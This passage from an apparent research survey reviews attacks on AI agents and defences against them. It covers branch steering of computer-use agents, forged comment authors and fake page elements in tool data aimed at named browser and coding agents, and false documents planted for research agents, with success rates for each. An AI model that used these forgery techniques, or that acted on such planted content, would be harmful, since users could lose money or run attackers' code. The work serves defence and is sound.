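Foerster and colleagues also altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website until UI-TARS misread the rest of the page. The user wanted the site's natural products database, but the model chose the link to a particular drug and justified the choice by calling the drug a natural product. Designing the banner required access to the model's internal workings, so this attack is harder to carry out than the false notice.

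They rank attackers' goals by what the plan must already contain. An attacker can send the agent to another site, or make its task fail, with one false observation. Diverting a bank transfer is harder because the user must have asked for a transfer and the attacker must falsify at least two observations consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

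Misleading content can also misdirect a click without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues asked CaMeL-NOVA to upvote a forum post and placed misleading content on the page. In 4 of 5 runs, the program followed the intended branch and carried out the intended step, but the quarantined model returned the position of another post's downvote button.

### Checking what the agent sees

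One response is to check each observation against another source. Foerster and colleagues tested two such redundancy checks. In the first, a separate model compares the quarantined model's report with the page's underlying structure, the list of elements from which the browser draws the page. The second adds a model from a different company, which uses the screenshot to check whether the reported element fits the instruction.

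| | Page-structure check | Added second model |
|---|---|---|
| False notices detected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks flagged, all applications | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Harmless tasks flagged, Chrome only | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The detection rates come from different attacks, so they do not show which check is better. The page-structure check was tested on advertisements made of an image and a link. The browser places these in a frame labelled as advertising, and the label can reveal the attack. The second model was tested on a harder version, which uses advertising formats that also let the advertiser supply code. With that code, the attacker can replace the label with one that mentions cookies.

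Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices. A check strict enough to stop most fake notices would also interrupt much ordinary browsing, although samples of 8 and 10 give only rough rates. The altered banner evaded both checks even after Foerster and colleagues tuned them to accept many false alarms. The checks also raised the cost of running 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37.

### A benchmark for branch steering

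*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test called STEER-Bench. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's dose. The environment records what the agent did, and an attack counts as successful if the specified harm occurred.

Two existing designs were tested against 74 attack configurations. A standard agent, which looks at the screen and chooses its next action one step at a time, fell for 67 of them, or 90.5 percent. CaMeL-NOVA, which fixes its plan in advance, did almost no better, falling for 65, or 87.8 percent.

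Both agents read the screen with UI-TARS, a small and dated model, so stronger models might do better. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult attacks of a somewhat different kind on Anthropic's computer-use tool. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both times sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's.

### Limits fixed for each branch

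Zingrillo and colleagues also propose a defence, COBRA, which leaves the agent free to misread the screen and restricts what can follow. As in CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a branching program before the agent sees any untrusted material. COBRA then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code lists the program's branches and the condition for each.
2. The planner attaches limits to every branch: which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there, and which values it may send.
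3. During the run, the quarantined model reports what it sees in a declared format, such as a date or a price. The program uses the report to choose a branch, and COBRA activates that branch's limits.
4. Software between the agent and the network compares each outgoing web request or tool call with the active limits and stops any that break them.

If the active branch permits a payment of $40, for example, a request to pay $80 does not leave the computer. Requests are also easier to check than clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning but the request it produces names a site and an operation. A branch nested inside another inherits the outer branch's limits, and its own permissions end when the program leaves it.

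COBRA should stop the false cookie notice at the last step. The agent still clicks on the advertisement, but the attacker's site is not on the branch's list of permitted sites. Such a list would not stop the altered banner on the medicines website, because the wrong link leads to a page on the same site.

COBRA needs a user-approved description of a site's operations to tell them apart. On WASP, an existing set of web attacks, COBRA without such descriptions stopped 5 of 19 unauthorised requests. The other 14, which stayed on the permitted site, all succeeded. With descriptions, COBRA stopped all 19. Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 browser tasks.

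### What the ablations show

None of STEER-Bench's 199 attack runs succeeded against the complete COBRA. In 138 runs without an attack, the limits blocked a legitimate action four times, hence the reported 97 percent of normal utility. Zingrillo and colleagues then repeated each attack with one protection switched off, a procedure called ablation.

| Protection switched off | Attack runs | Attack success |
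|---|---|---|
| Limits on values, such as an amount | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rules on where a required value may come from | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of altered site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from untrusted content | 9 | 67% |
| Removal of permissions after a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
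| Limits inside deeply nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Of the 199 attacks, 174 succeeded. Each protection therefore stops attacks that the rest of the system would have let through. Where fewer than 100 percent of a group's attacks succeeded, another check or the model's own refusal stopped the rest. Zingrillo and colleagues designed each group of attacks around one part of their system, so the percentages are weak evidence of which attacks are common in practice.

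The quality of the limits depends on the planner that writes them. For 30 cases, Zingrillo and colleagues decided by hand which operations the user had authorised and compared their answers with the generated limits. The two agreed in 28 cases. Of the remaining two, the limits blocked an authorised operation in one and permitted an unauthorised operation in the other.

COBRA also reduces task completion more outside STEER-Bench. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent as a standard agent and 38.8 percent when it filled both roles in COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of planning without seeing the screen.

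### A permitted payment for a bicycle that never arrived

Suppose Nadia has agreed to buy a used bicycle through an online marketplace. She tells her agent to pay the seller £240 once the bicycle has been delivered. The planner writes a program that opens the order page and reads the delivery status. If the status is "delivered", the program pays. Otherwise, it stops and reports back. The payment branch permits only a payment of exactly £240 to this seller through the marketplace.

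The seller keeps the bicycle but marks the order as delivered. The quarantined model reads the page correctly and outputs "delivered", so the program enters the payment branch. COBRA checks the outgoing request against the limits and allows the payment because the site, operation, recipient and amount all match.

The limits would have stopped a request to pay £2,400 or to pay somebody else, but they don't check whether the bicycle arrived. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that checking requests "does not independently establish the truth of a branch condition". The agent has control-flow integrity here because the payment was in the plan, but it lacks data-flow integrity because Nadia authorised payment only after delivery.

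The redundancy checks wouldn't help either, because the screenshot and the page structure both contain the word "delivered", and a second model would read it the same way. The seller also avoids the difficulty that Foerster and colleagues describe for bank transfers, where an outsider has to falsify at least two observations to divert the money. The seller is already the rightful recipient, so he needs to falsify only one.

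COBRA caps the amount of each payment but not the number of payments. If the marketplace is slow to confirm and the plan includes a second way to pay, the agent could make two requests for £240, each within the limits, and Nadia could lose £480. Zingrillo and colleagues say they did not test whether a fallback can repeat an operation in this way.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, consider a related attack, in which a false answer makes an agent pick the wrong item from several. They suggest asking the model about all the candidates at once and treating several positive answers as a sign of tampering. Nadia's agent has only one order page, so it has nothing to compare it with. Qu and colleagues give a similar reason for considering the protection of an agent's judgment the least developed kind of defence. The agent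 cannot set the untrusted data aside, because that data is the evidence it has to judge.

### Asking the user before the plan is final

If the user's permission depends on a condition that only an untrusted observation can establish, COBRA's planner is supposed to ask the user before it commits to a plan. It does the same when the request leaves out an important value that no authorised source can supply. COBRA treats the user's answer as trusted for that task.

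The planner asked for such a value in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked one. For instance, when told to send an order to the saved delivery address, it asked the user to state the address. It asked no needless questions in 11 cases where the request was complete.

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested what happened after the question, using 11 tasks and a simulated user. Without an attack, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when the user supplied the missing value. When the user instead told it to rely on the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. The user therefore has to look up the detail that the agent was meant to find. No attack succeeded under either answer. Zingrillo and colleagues add that these runs concern missing values and do not show that COBRA can reliably verify factual conditions.

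Nadia's request also raises a timing problem. COBRA asks its questions only while it is making the plan, so that nothing on a web page can prompt new ones later. At that point the bicycle is still on its way, and she cannot say whether it will arrive. She could wait until it arrives and then tell the agent to pay. Her answer would be good evidence, because the seller had no part in it, but the agent would no longer be waiting and checking for her. Even so, answering one question about a fact she knows first-hand is less work than responding to a long series of approval prompts.

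### Checking a claim against another source

Instead of asking, an agent could look for independent evidence, as Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA does. Before SA-CUA trusts a value from an untrusted part of the screen, a component that has not seen the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact book or official documentation. Ordinary code then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but cannot argue for a value of their own choosing.

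In 78 test tasks, an attacker had replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a similar-looking email address. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. With GPT-5.6 Luna as planner, it completed 69.2 percent of these tasks, compared with 60.3 percent for an unprotected agent, which often adopted the false value. On 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, SA-CUA completed 38.9 percent, compared with 58.3 percent without protection. Its rate was lower partly because some tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm.

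For Nadia, the delivery company's own website would be a better source than the seller's order page. But the tracking number would probably still come from the seller, who could supply the number of another parcel that really was delivered. Seip and colleagues concede that an agent cannot check some conditions at all. In their example, a user asks the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, but the only description of the laptop is the seller's.

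## Forged authors and page elements in agent data

Some false content contradicts a record that the agent's own software can consult. An email service records which account sent a message, and GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, records who posted each comment. An outsider can't edit those records, but the model reads them as text, next to text that outsiders wrote. An attacker can therefore write a comment that makes the model see a second comment by someone who never posted one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this method agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker disguises their own data as data that the agent has good reason to trust.

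### What a tool vouches for

An email tool returns each message as a set of named fields. The email service fills in the sender's address and the message's identification number, while the sender controls the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call the address and number trusted data, meaning data that a tool or the agent generates by its own logic. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control, directly or indirectly. On a shopping page, the number that a browser agent assigns to a button is trusted, while a customer's review is untrusted. The agent's history of tool calls is also trusted.

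Users rely on the trusted fields when they set limits on an agent. For example, a developer who meets a known error might tell a coding agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommends, because anyone with an account can recommend one. The agents that Choi and colleagues tested generally respected this limit. To get around it, the attacker posts a comment that contains a fake second comment, with a maintainer named as its author. GitHub returns the text as a single comment by a stranger, but the model reads it as two comments, and the agent runs the stranger's command as the maintainer's fix.

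### Why a model misreads what a parser would not

Many tools return data as JSON, a text format that uses punctuation marks called delimiters to show where each record and field begins and ends. Conventional software reads JSON with a parser, a program that applies the format's rules exactly. If someone types a delimiter into a comment, the tool escapes it by adding a character that tells the parser to treat the delimiter as ordinary text. Older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command, need delimiters that the parser accepts as real.

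A language model has no such rules to apply. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that delimiters do not stop untrusted text from imitating trusted input. Choi and colleagues found that escaped delimiters still misled the models, as did punctuation that JSON does not use as a delimiter. With GPT-5.2, five variants succeeded between 35.8 and 43.3 percent of the time.

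The overall structure of the forgery mattered more. Complete fake records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts across six models, compared with 11.8 to 20.0 percent for fake fields that did not form a proper record. The models apparently respond more to the pattern of a record than to the exact marks around it, which is why escaping gives little protection.

### The two equations

Choi and colleagues use two equations to separate this attack from an injected command. The first describes instruction injection:

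LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈_II LLM(I || D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The second describes agent data injection:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈_ADI LLM(I, (D_T || D_A, D_U))

- LLM(…) is one call to the language model, which returns tool calls and a final answer.
- I is the instruction, made up of the developer's and the user's prompts.
- D_T is the trusted data and D_U the untrusted data. Together they form the agent data, D = (D_T, D_U).
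- D_A is the text that the attacker supplies.
- The sign || means that the text on its right sits inside the component on its left.
- The sign ≈ means that both sides produce almost the same output. The subscripts II and ADI name the attack for which this holds.

The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the attacker can write only where outsiders are allowed to. In the first equation, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the user's instruction, and it takes up the attacker's task. In the second, it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data, so it continues the user's task but relies on a false author or a false button. A defence that stops the model from treating data as instructions blocks only the first substitution.

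An ordinary lie fits neither equation. The model correctly treats it as an outsider's statement and accepts it as true. Choi and colleagues make this distinction between their attack and résumés with hidden, invented work experience. In the résumé case, the screening model treats the invented experience as the applicant's own text, and no trusted field is involved.

### Tests on six models

The first test measured how often models misread a single tool result. Its 157 cases were based on calendars, shared files, emails, GitHub discussions, paper reviews and web pages. Most of the questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

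| Model | JSON data | Web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

When nobody interfered, the models could read the data well enough to answer 81.2 to 84.8 percent of the JSON questions and at least 97.8 percent of the web-page questions correctly. Web pages gave the attacker an extra advantage because real browser agents do not escape the marks that separate page elements, so a forgery can copy those marks exactly.

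All six models date from 2025. Choi, in *Agent Data Injection*, reports that the web-page attack also works with the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

### Affected products and the vendors' responses

Choi and colleagues got the attack to work on three kinds of product:

- **Browser agents.** Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser clicked a button that the attacker had chosen. One planted product review was enough to turn a request for a summary of the reviews into a purchase.
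- **Coding agents.** Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran a command from a forged maintainer. They also accepted a malicious code change without looking at it, because its description contained a forged record of the agent having already fetched and read harmless code.
- **Assistants connected to messages.** ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender of an email. Claude Code, when connected to Slack, attributed a message to the channel's administrator.

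The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, and Choi and colleagues recovered the format for every product. The browser attack failed only against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers instead of numbering them in order as the others do. The attacker therefore could not predict the purchase button's identifier.

Confirmation prompts did not help much. Claude in Chrome's prompt for permission to click did not identify the target. Claude Code's prompt described the malicious package as the maintainer's suggestion because the model that wrote the description had already misread the comment.

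Choi and colleagues reported the problems to all the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of writing.

### Which defences helped

A second test put the attack into AgentDojo, with 96 of its user tasks and GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. Choi and colleagues wrote 108 attacks with forged data and compared them with the benchmark's 935 existing attacks with injected commands. The commands almost never worked. Their success rate was 0.2 percent with no added defence and between 0.0 and 0.7 percent across all the set-ups. The forged data did far better:

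| Defence | How it works | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
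| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from a quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where data flows | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls and their arguments against rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence between data | 0.0% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the injected commands were the benchmark's standard texts, and Ma and colleagues found in their rewriting experiments that tuned commands succeed more often. Even so, an agent that resisted nearly every standard command accepted about half of the forgeries.

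Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 commands and none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck let 94 forgeries pass, because an agent applying what looks like the maintainer's fix is doing what the user asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason in only one case.

Separating the planner from the data halved the number of successful attacks. The quarantined model still misread the forged records and extracted false values, which the program then used as planned. Progent stopped attacks when its rules restricted the argument the attacker falsified, but it had no suitable rule for more than a fifth of the attacks.

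Only strict data-flow tracking stopped every attack. A forged sender keeps the untrusted label of the email body that contains it, however well it imitates a real field, so the defence works even if the model misreads the record. The normal mode should have worked the same way in many cases, but Choi and colleagues found that the software lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported this as a bug. Strict mode also blocked legitimate work, and the agent completed 36.5 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without added defences.

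Random field names barely reduced task completion by comparison, with 83.3 percent of tasks completed. In the single-model test, they cut the attack success rate on JSON from at least 31.3 percent to at most 3.0 percent. Most of the attacks that still worked in the agent test added an item to a list. For instance, when the user asked for the total of all transactions, the model included a fake transaction even though its field names had the wrong suffix. Stripping all delimiter-like characters from outsiders' text also worked fairly well, but it damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on JSON fell to between 67.9 and 72.3 percent.

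### Values presented as corrections

An attacker can also present a false value as authoritative without imitating the format of a trusted field. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests. A language model studies a normal run, finds text that an outsider could edit, and chooses a harmful goal. An attacking model then rewrites the planted text for up to 12 rounds. The successful attacks included false values presented as corrections to an outdated record, as platform requirements, or as the user's saved preferences.

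In one case, a simulated customer asks for a meal delivery to the hospital where they work. The agent takes the address from the customer's profile and the dish from a restaurant's listing. The attacker controls the dish's name and puts a notice there that the hospital department has moved. The agent sends the meal to the attacker's address even after the customer questions the change, citing a "verified platform record" as its reason.

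Wang and colleagues count text as an attack if its owner had no authority to decide what it states. A restaurant may set its own prices, so a changed price is not an attack, but it has no say over where a customer lives or works. A job applicant may describe their own skills but cannot announce that the personnel department has approved the hire. Unrelated third parties, such as the sender of an email that turns up in a search, have no authority over the task. The rule deliberately excludes false claims about matters the owner may speak on, such as an applicant's invented expertise.

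The final set has 183 attacks on three benchmarks: AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (work at a command line). The main comparison used a common subset of these, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model for nearly every defence:

| Defence | How it works | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task around each tool result | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
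| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether a text disturbs a detector model | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% |
| MELON | Reruns steps without the user's task and compares the calls | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| PromptArmor | Deletes passages that look like injections | 35.4% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| DRIFT | Fixes a plan and expected arguments in advance | 22.9% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
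| Meta-SecAlign | Uses a model trained to ignore commands in data | 2.1% | 11.8% | no result |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from a quarantined model | 0.0% | no result | 0.0% |

These rates cover all the attacks, including many meant to make the agent take an extra action. Wang and colleagues do not count how often each kind of false claim appeared. On AppWorld, attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one.

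The lowest figures are the least reliable. Meta-SecAlign runs on a small model that completed only 22.9 percent of AppWorld tasks, and it reached the planted text in 4 of 48 attacks there. CaMeL's program reached the text in 20 of the 48 attacks on AppWorld and in none on Terminal-Bench, where it completed no tasks. Even in those 20, the software may have given the program an unaltered copy of the data. Choi and colleagues measured a success rate of 25.0 percent against CaMeL without policies, so its zeros here are weak evidence of resistance.

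DRIFT's results are more informative because it completed 68.9 to 83.7 percent of tasks. It compares each argument with a list drawn up before the agent reads anything. If an argument depends on something the agent has not yet found, such as a recipient named in a file, the list has no value for it, so DRIFT skips the check.

### Forged records and false claims

A forged author and a false claim about the world may look equally convincing to a model, but software can check the forged author. The true value already exists somewhere outside the attacker's reach:

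| What the attacker falsifies | Where the true value is | A check that ordinary code could make |
|---|---|---|
| The author of a comment | GitHub's account records | Accept fixes only from accounts recorded as maintainers |
| The button behind a number | The agent's map from numbers to page elements | Compare the real button's label with the one the model named |
| A past code review | The agent's log of tool calls | Refuse the change unless the log shows that the agent fetched the code |
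| A customer's delivery address | The customer's profile | Refuse any other address unless the customer confirms it |

Choi and colleagues did not test these checks, and each one needs a developer who foresees the risk. But none of them requires judging whether a text is honest. No such table is possible for an applicant's claim to be a security expert, or for the seller's claim to have delivered the bicycle, because the software has a record of who made the claim but not of whether it is true.

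GitHub already applies the first check in one of its products. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks content by its author's recorded relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. According to GitHub's documentation, a gateway removes everything below a chosen level before it reaches the model. This removes a stranger's entire comment, including any imitation of a maintainer inside it. GitHub (2025) also offers a simpler "lockdown mode" for public projects, which users have to switch on. It hides content written by people who lack permission to change the code.

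The filter protects best when the agent can do without outsiders' text. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read them, and GitHub Next suggests a lower filter level for this work, which lets a forged record back in. Maintainers can also approve a single comment with an emoji reaction, and a maintainer who misses a forgery would let it through. Web pages pose the same problem. Nikolić and colleagues replace user-written parts of a page with labelled placeholders, so a fake button in a review never reaches the agent. But if a user wants a summary of the reviews, some model has to read them.

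### Would signed metadata close the gap?

A digital signature can prove which server sent an email and that nobody has altered it since. In the attacks on email assistants, the signature would still be valid, because the attacker sends an unaltered email from their own account and imitates a second message in its body. The imitated message has no signature of its own, but that helps only if the system checks for one.

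The random field names show what happens when the model itself has to check where data came from. The suffix works much like a signature because an outsider can't produce it, and the prompt told the models to trust only fields that carry it. The models followed this rule almost perfectly when they had to read out one field, but often failed when they had to add up a list. Ordinary code would have dropped every item with the wrong suffix. Separately stored metadata therefore closes most of this gap if code checks it, but much less if the metadata goes back into the model's context as more text.

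Digital signatures would help where the agent's software has no record of who wrote something. In a forwarded email, for example, the original author's name appears in the body, where the forwarder can write anything. The forwarder's email service can't verify that name, but it could be verified with the original author's signature.

Neither measure helps in an example from GitHub Next, where an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and the filter still classes the comments as approved. Choi and colleagues also assume that the tools are not malicious, and the trusted fields depend on this. Girrens and Wang point out that a tool's supplier writes its description, and that a malicious description can steer the planner towards a compromised tool before the agent has read any outside data.

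## Research agents given false documents

A research agent searches for material on a question, reads what it finds and writes a summary or report. Much of that material makes claims that no software record can confirm, such as a charity's account of its own work. Schlichtkrull measured how often language models pass such claims on to users and proposed automated fact-checking as a defence. In 2026 several teams gave false documents to agents that could run their own searches, and found that a single document was often enough to change the answer.

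### Sixty invented documents

Schlichtkrull used Claude Opus 4 to draft 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products, then edited them by hand to make them plausible. Each scenario pairs a user's task with a short text that an agent has supposedly found while working on it. One of the finance texts advertises a cryptocurrency trading scheme with steady returns of 8 to 12 percent a month. The model being tested decides whether to pass the information on to the user, answering yes or no with a brief reason.

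The 19 models relayed between 61.7 percent of the texts (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3 percent (Command R+, Command A and the smallest Gemma 3). Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both added to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Average of 19 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.7% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
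| Refutation | 39.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 15.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

Without this help, the models did worst on charities, where they relayed 99.5 percent of the texts and 18 of the 19 models relayed every one. The average rates were 98.2 percent for useless products, 97.7 percent for law, 90.0 percent for politics, 75.0 percent for health care and 71.4 percent for finance. Caution in one area did not carry over to another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health-care texts but accepted all ten charity texts.

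Larger models did not consistently relay fewer of the texts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 relayed 78.3 percent of them, and the 405-billion-parameter version relayed 95.0 percent. Among Google's models, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro relayed 73.3 percent and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash relayed 93.3 percent.

### What the test leaves open

All 60 texts were attacks, and Schlichtkrull reports no results for true documents, so a model that answered no to everything would have had a perfect score. This matters most for the source warnings, which lowered the rate more than the refutations did in all 19 models. After a source warning, the small Llama model went from passing on 78.3 percent of the texts to passing on none. It may have used good judgement, or it may have rejected anything that came with a warning. Attaching equally critical notes to some true documents would have shown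 which.

The yes-or-no format is also stricter than real research. An agent could help its user by mentioning the trading scheme and warning that the promised returns look fraudulent, but a yes counts as a failure regardless of the explanation.

The models also did no searching. Schlichtkrull wrote a correct refutation for each scenario and put it in the prompt, presented as fact-checking information that the agent had also found. The low rates therefore measure how models behave when they already have a refutation. An agent on the web has to notice that it needs one and then find it.

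General advice to be sceptical did less. Grok 3 passed on 91.7 percent of the texts with a plain prompt and 65.0 percent with the official prompt used on the social network X, which includes advice not to trust sources blindly. Removing the sceptical advice raised the rate only to 70.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from something else in the official prompt. The advice mattered more when the model also had a refutation. It then passed on 23.3 percent of the texts with the advice and about 34 percent without it.

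### Fact-checking in five steps

Schlichtkrull wants agents to stay persuadable, so their task is "identifying what not to be persuaded by". Careful human readers do this by looking for other sources and checking who is making the claim. He proposes building automated fact-checking into agents, which tries to do the same with software and is an established research field.

Suppose a user asks an agent to donate £50 to flood relief, and the agent finds the website of a charity it has no information about. The defence would have five steps:

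1. **Choose what to check.** Checking takes time and money, so the agent skips claims with little at stake. It would check whether the charity exists and ignore its description of the weather.
2. **Find evidence.** The agent looks for sources other than the charity's own site. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims tend to recur. Researchers usually regard this as cheating when they test fact-checking software, since a new claim has no fact-check yet, but an agent has no reason to avoid it.
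3. **Examine the source.** The agent gathers evidence about who runs the charity and how reliable they have been.
4. **Reach a verdict.** The agent weighs the evidence. It also needs a rule for cases where it finds nothing or where the evidence conflicts, such as holding the donation and telling the user.
5. **Explain the decision.** The agent tells the user which sources it believed and why, so that the user has a chance to notice a mistake.

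Charity fraud is a hard case for this method because donations peak straight after a disaster, before anyone has published well-sourced evidence. On the day after a flood, an honest new charity and a fraudulent one may have equally little written about them. The US Federal Trade Commission advises donors to find out who is behind a campaign and to check whether its photographs have been used elsewhere. Schlichtkrull notes that fact-checking software is weak at both tasks.

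### How accurate fact-checking software is

Schlichtkrull says that his defence gives no guarantee. The best fact-checking systems of 2024 correctly judged 60 to 65 percent of real claims. An attacker might also plant false evidence where they look for it, or word a claim so that popular systems misjudge it. He advises care with any agent that can make payments.

Later figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. Most come from AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies of 75.2 and 72.4 percent for two leading systems, HerO and InFact, but these figures measure only whether the verdict was correct. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, a verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the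 winning system scored 33 percent by this measure. The organisers had changed how they judged evidence since 2024, so the lower score does not mean that the software got worse.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report results for one small open model with 9 billion parameters. The model judged 65.0 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly when it searched a small store that held the relevant evidence. When it searched full collections of web pages or Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across three sets of claims. More elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss.

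The system also made mistakes when it had found the evidence. With the small stores, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself declined to decide on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite answer, but automatic rules meant to catch poorly supported verdicts replaced it. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But Pavlíček and colleagues point out that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which are the cases where the agent's fourth step needs a safe rule.

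These tests need true documents as well as false ones, because a test made up only of attacks can't measure how often an agent wrongly rejects true documents. Suppose an agent reads 100 documents, 5 of them false, and its fact-checker is right 65 percent of the time about true and false documents alike. It will catch about 3 of the 5 false documents and wrongly reject about 33 of the 95 true ones.

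### One false document among many true ones

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave agents a search tool and a small invented internet of 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. In total they used 15,476 articles and 587 questions. For each question, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. The models remained confident in their answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. The sample for that comparison was small, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

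Newer models did no better in *DRNOISE* (2026), whose 100 tasks require an agent to combine several records. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and made all three of its March deliveries on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier, though no single document names it. The attack adds one ordinary-looking trade review that names a different supplier.

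| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

This set-up favours the attacker, because the false document states its answer outright while the agent has to work out the true answer. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that also stated the answer outright, GPT-5.4's accuracy under attack rose from 12 to 63 percent. (The 12 percent comes from a single run, so it differs from the 15.7 percent in the table, which comes from three.) A false claim should therefore do less damage where the truth is easy to find, although the agent still adopted the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document.

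In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks to agents that write long reports, built by combining two open-source research frameworks with three models. Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusion the researchers had chosen for its task, but with one false document, an average of 54.7 percent did. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which kept its ordinary web search, adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of its reports after one false document and in 54 percent after three.

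Before the test, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The three models that later wrote the reports were among these five. A model could therefore endorse a document's conclusion in its report even though it had classified the same document as misleading when asked to check it.

In these experiments the false document was almost certain to reach the agent. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* indicates how much that matters. When its researchers inserted a false document directly into the search results, two open models gave the planted answer to about 80 percent of questions. When they left the documents among more than 100,000 others for the agent to find, the larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9 percent. The post cites no paper of its own and promotes a Salesforce security product.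 The questions were also very hard, and the larger model answered only 21.9 percent correctly without an attack. Still, the lower rate is probably a better guide to what an attacker can expect from publishing a page and waiting for agents to find it.

A false document can do harm either by getting an agent to adopt the falsehood or by leaving it unable to give an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the runs with each outcome separately in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*.

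### Why agents stop looking

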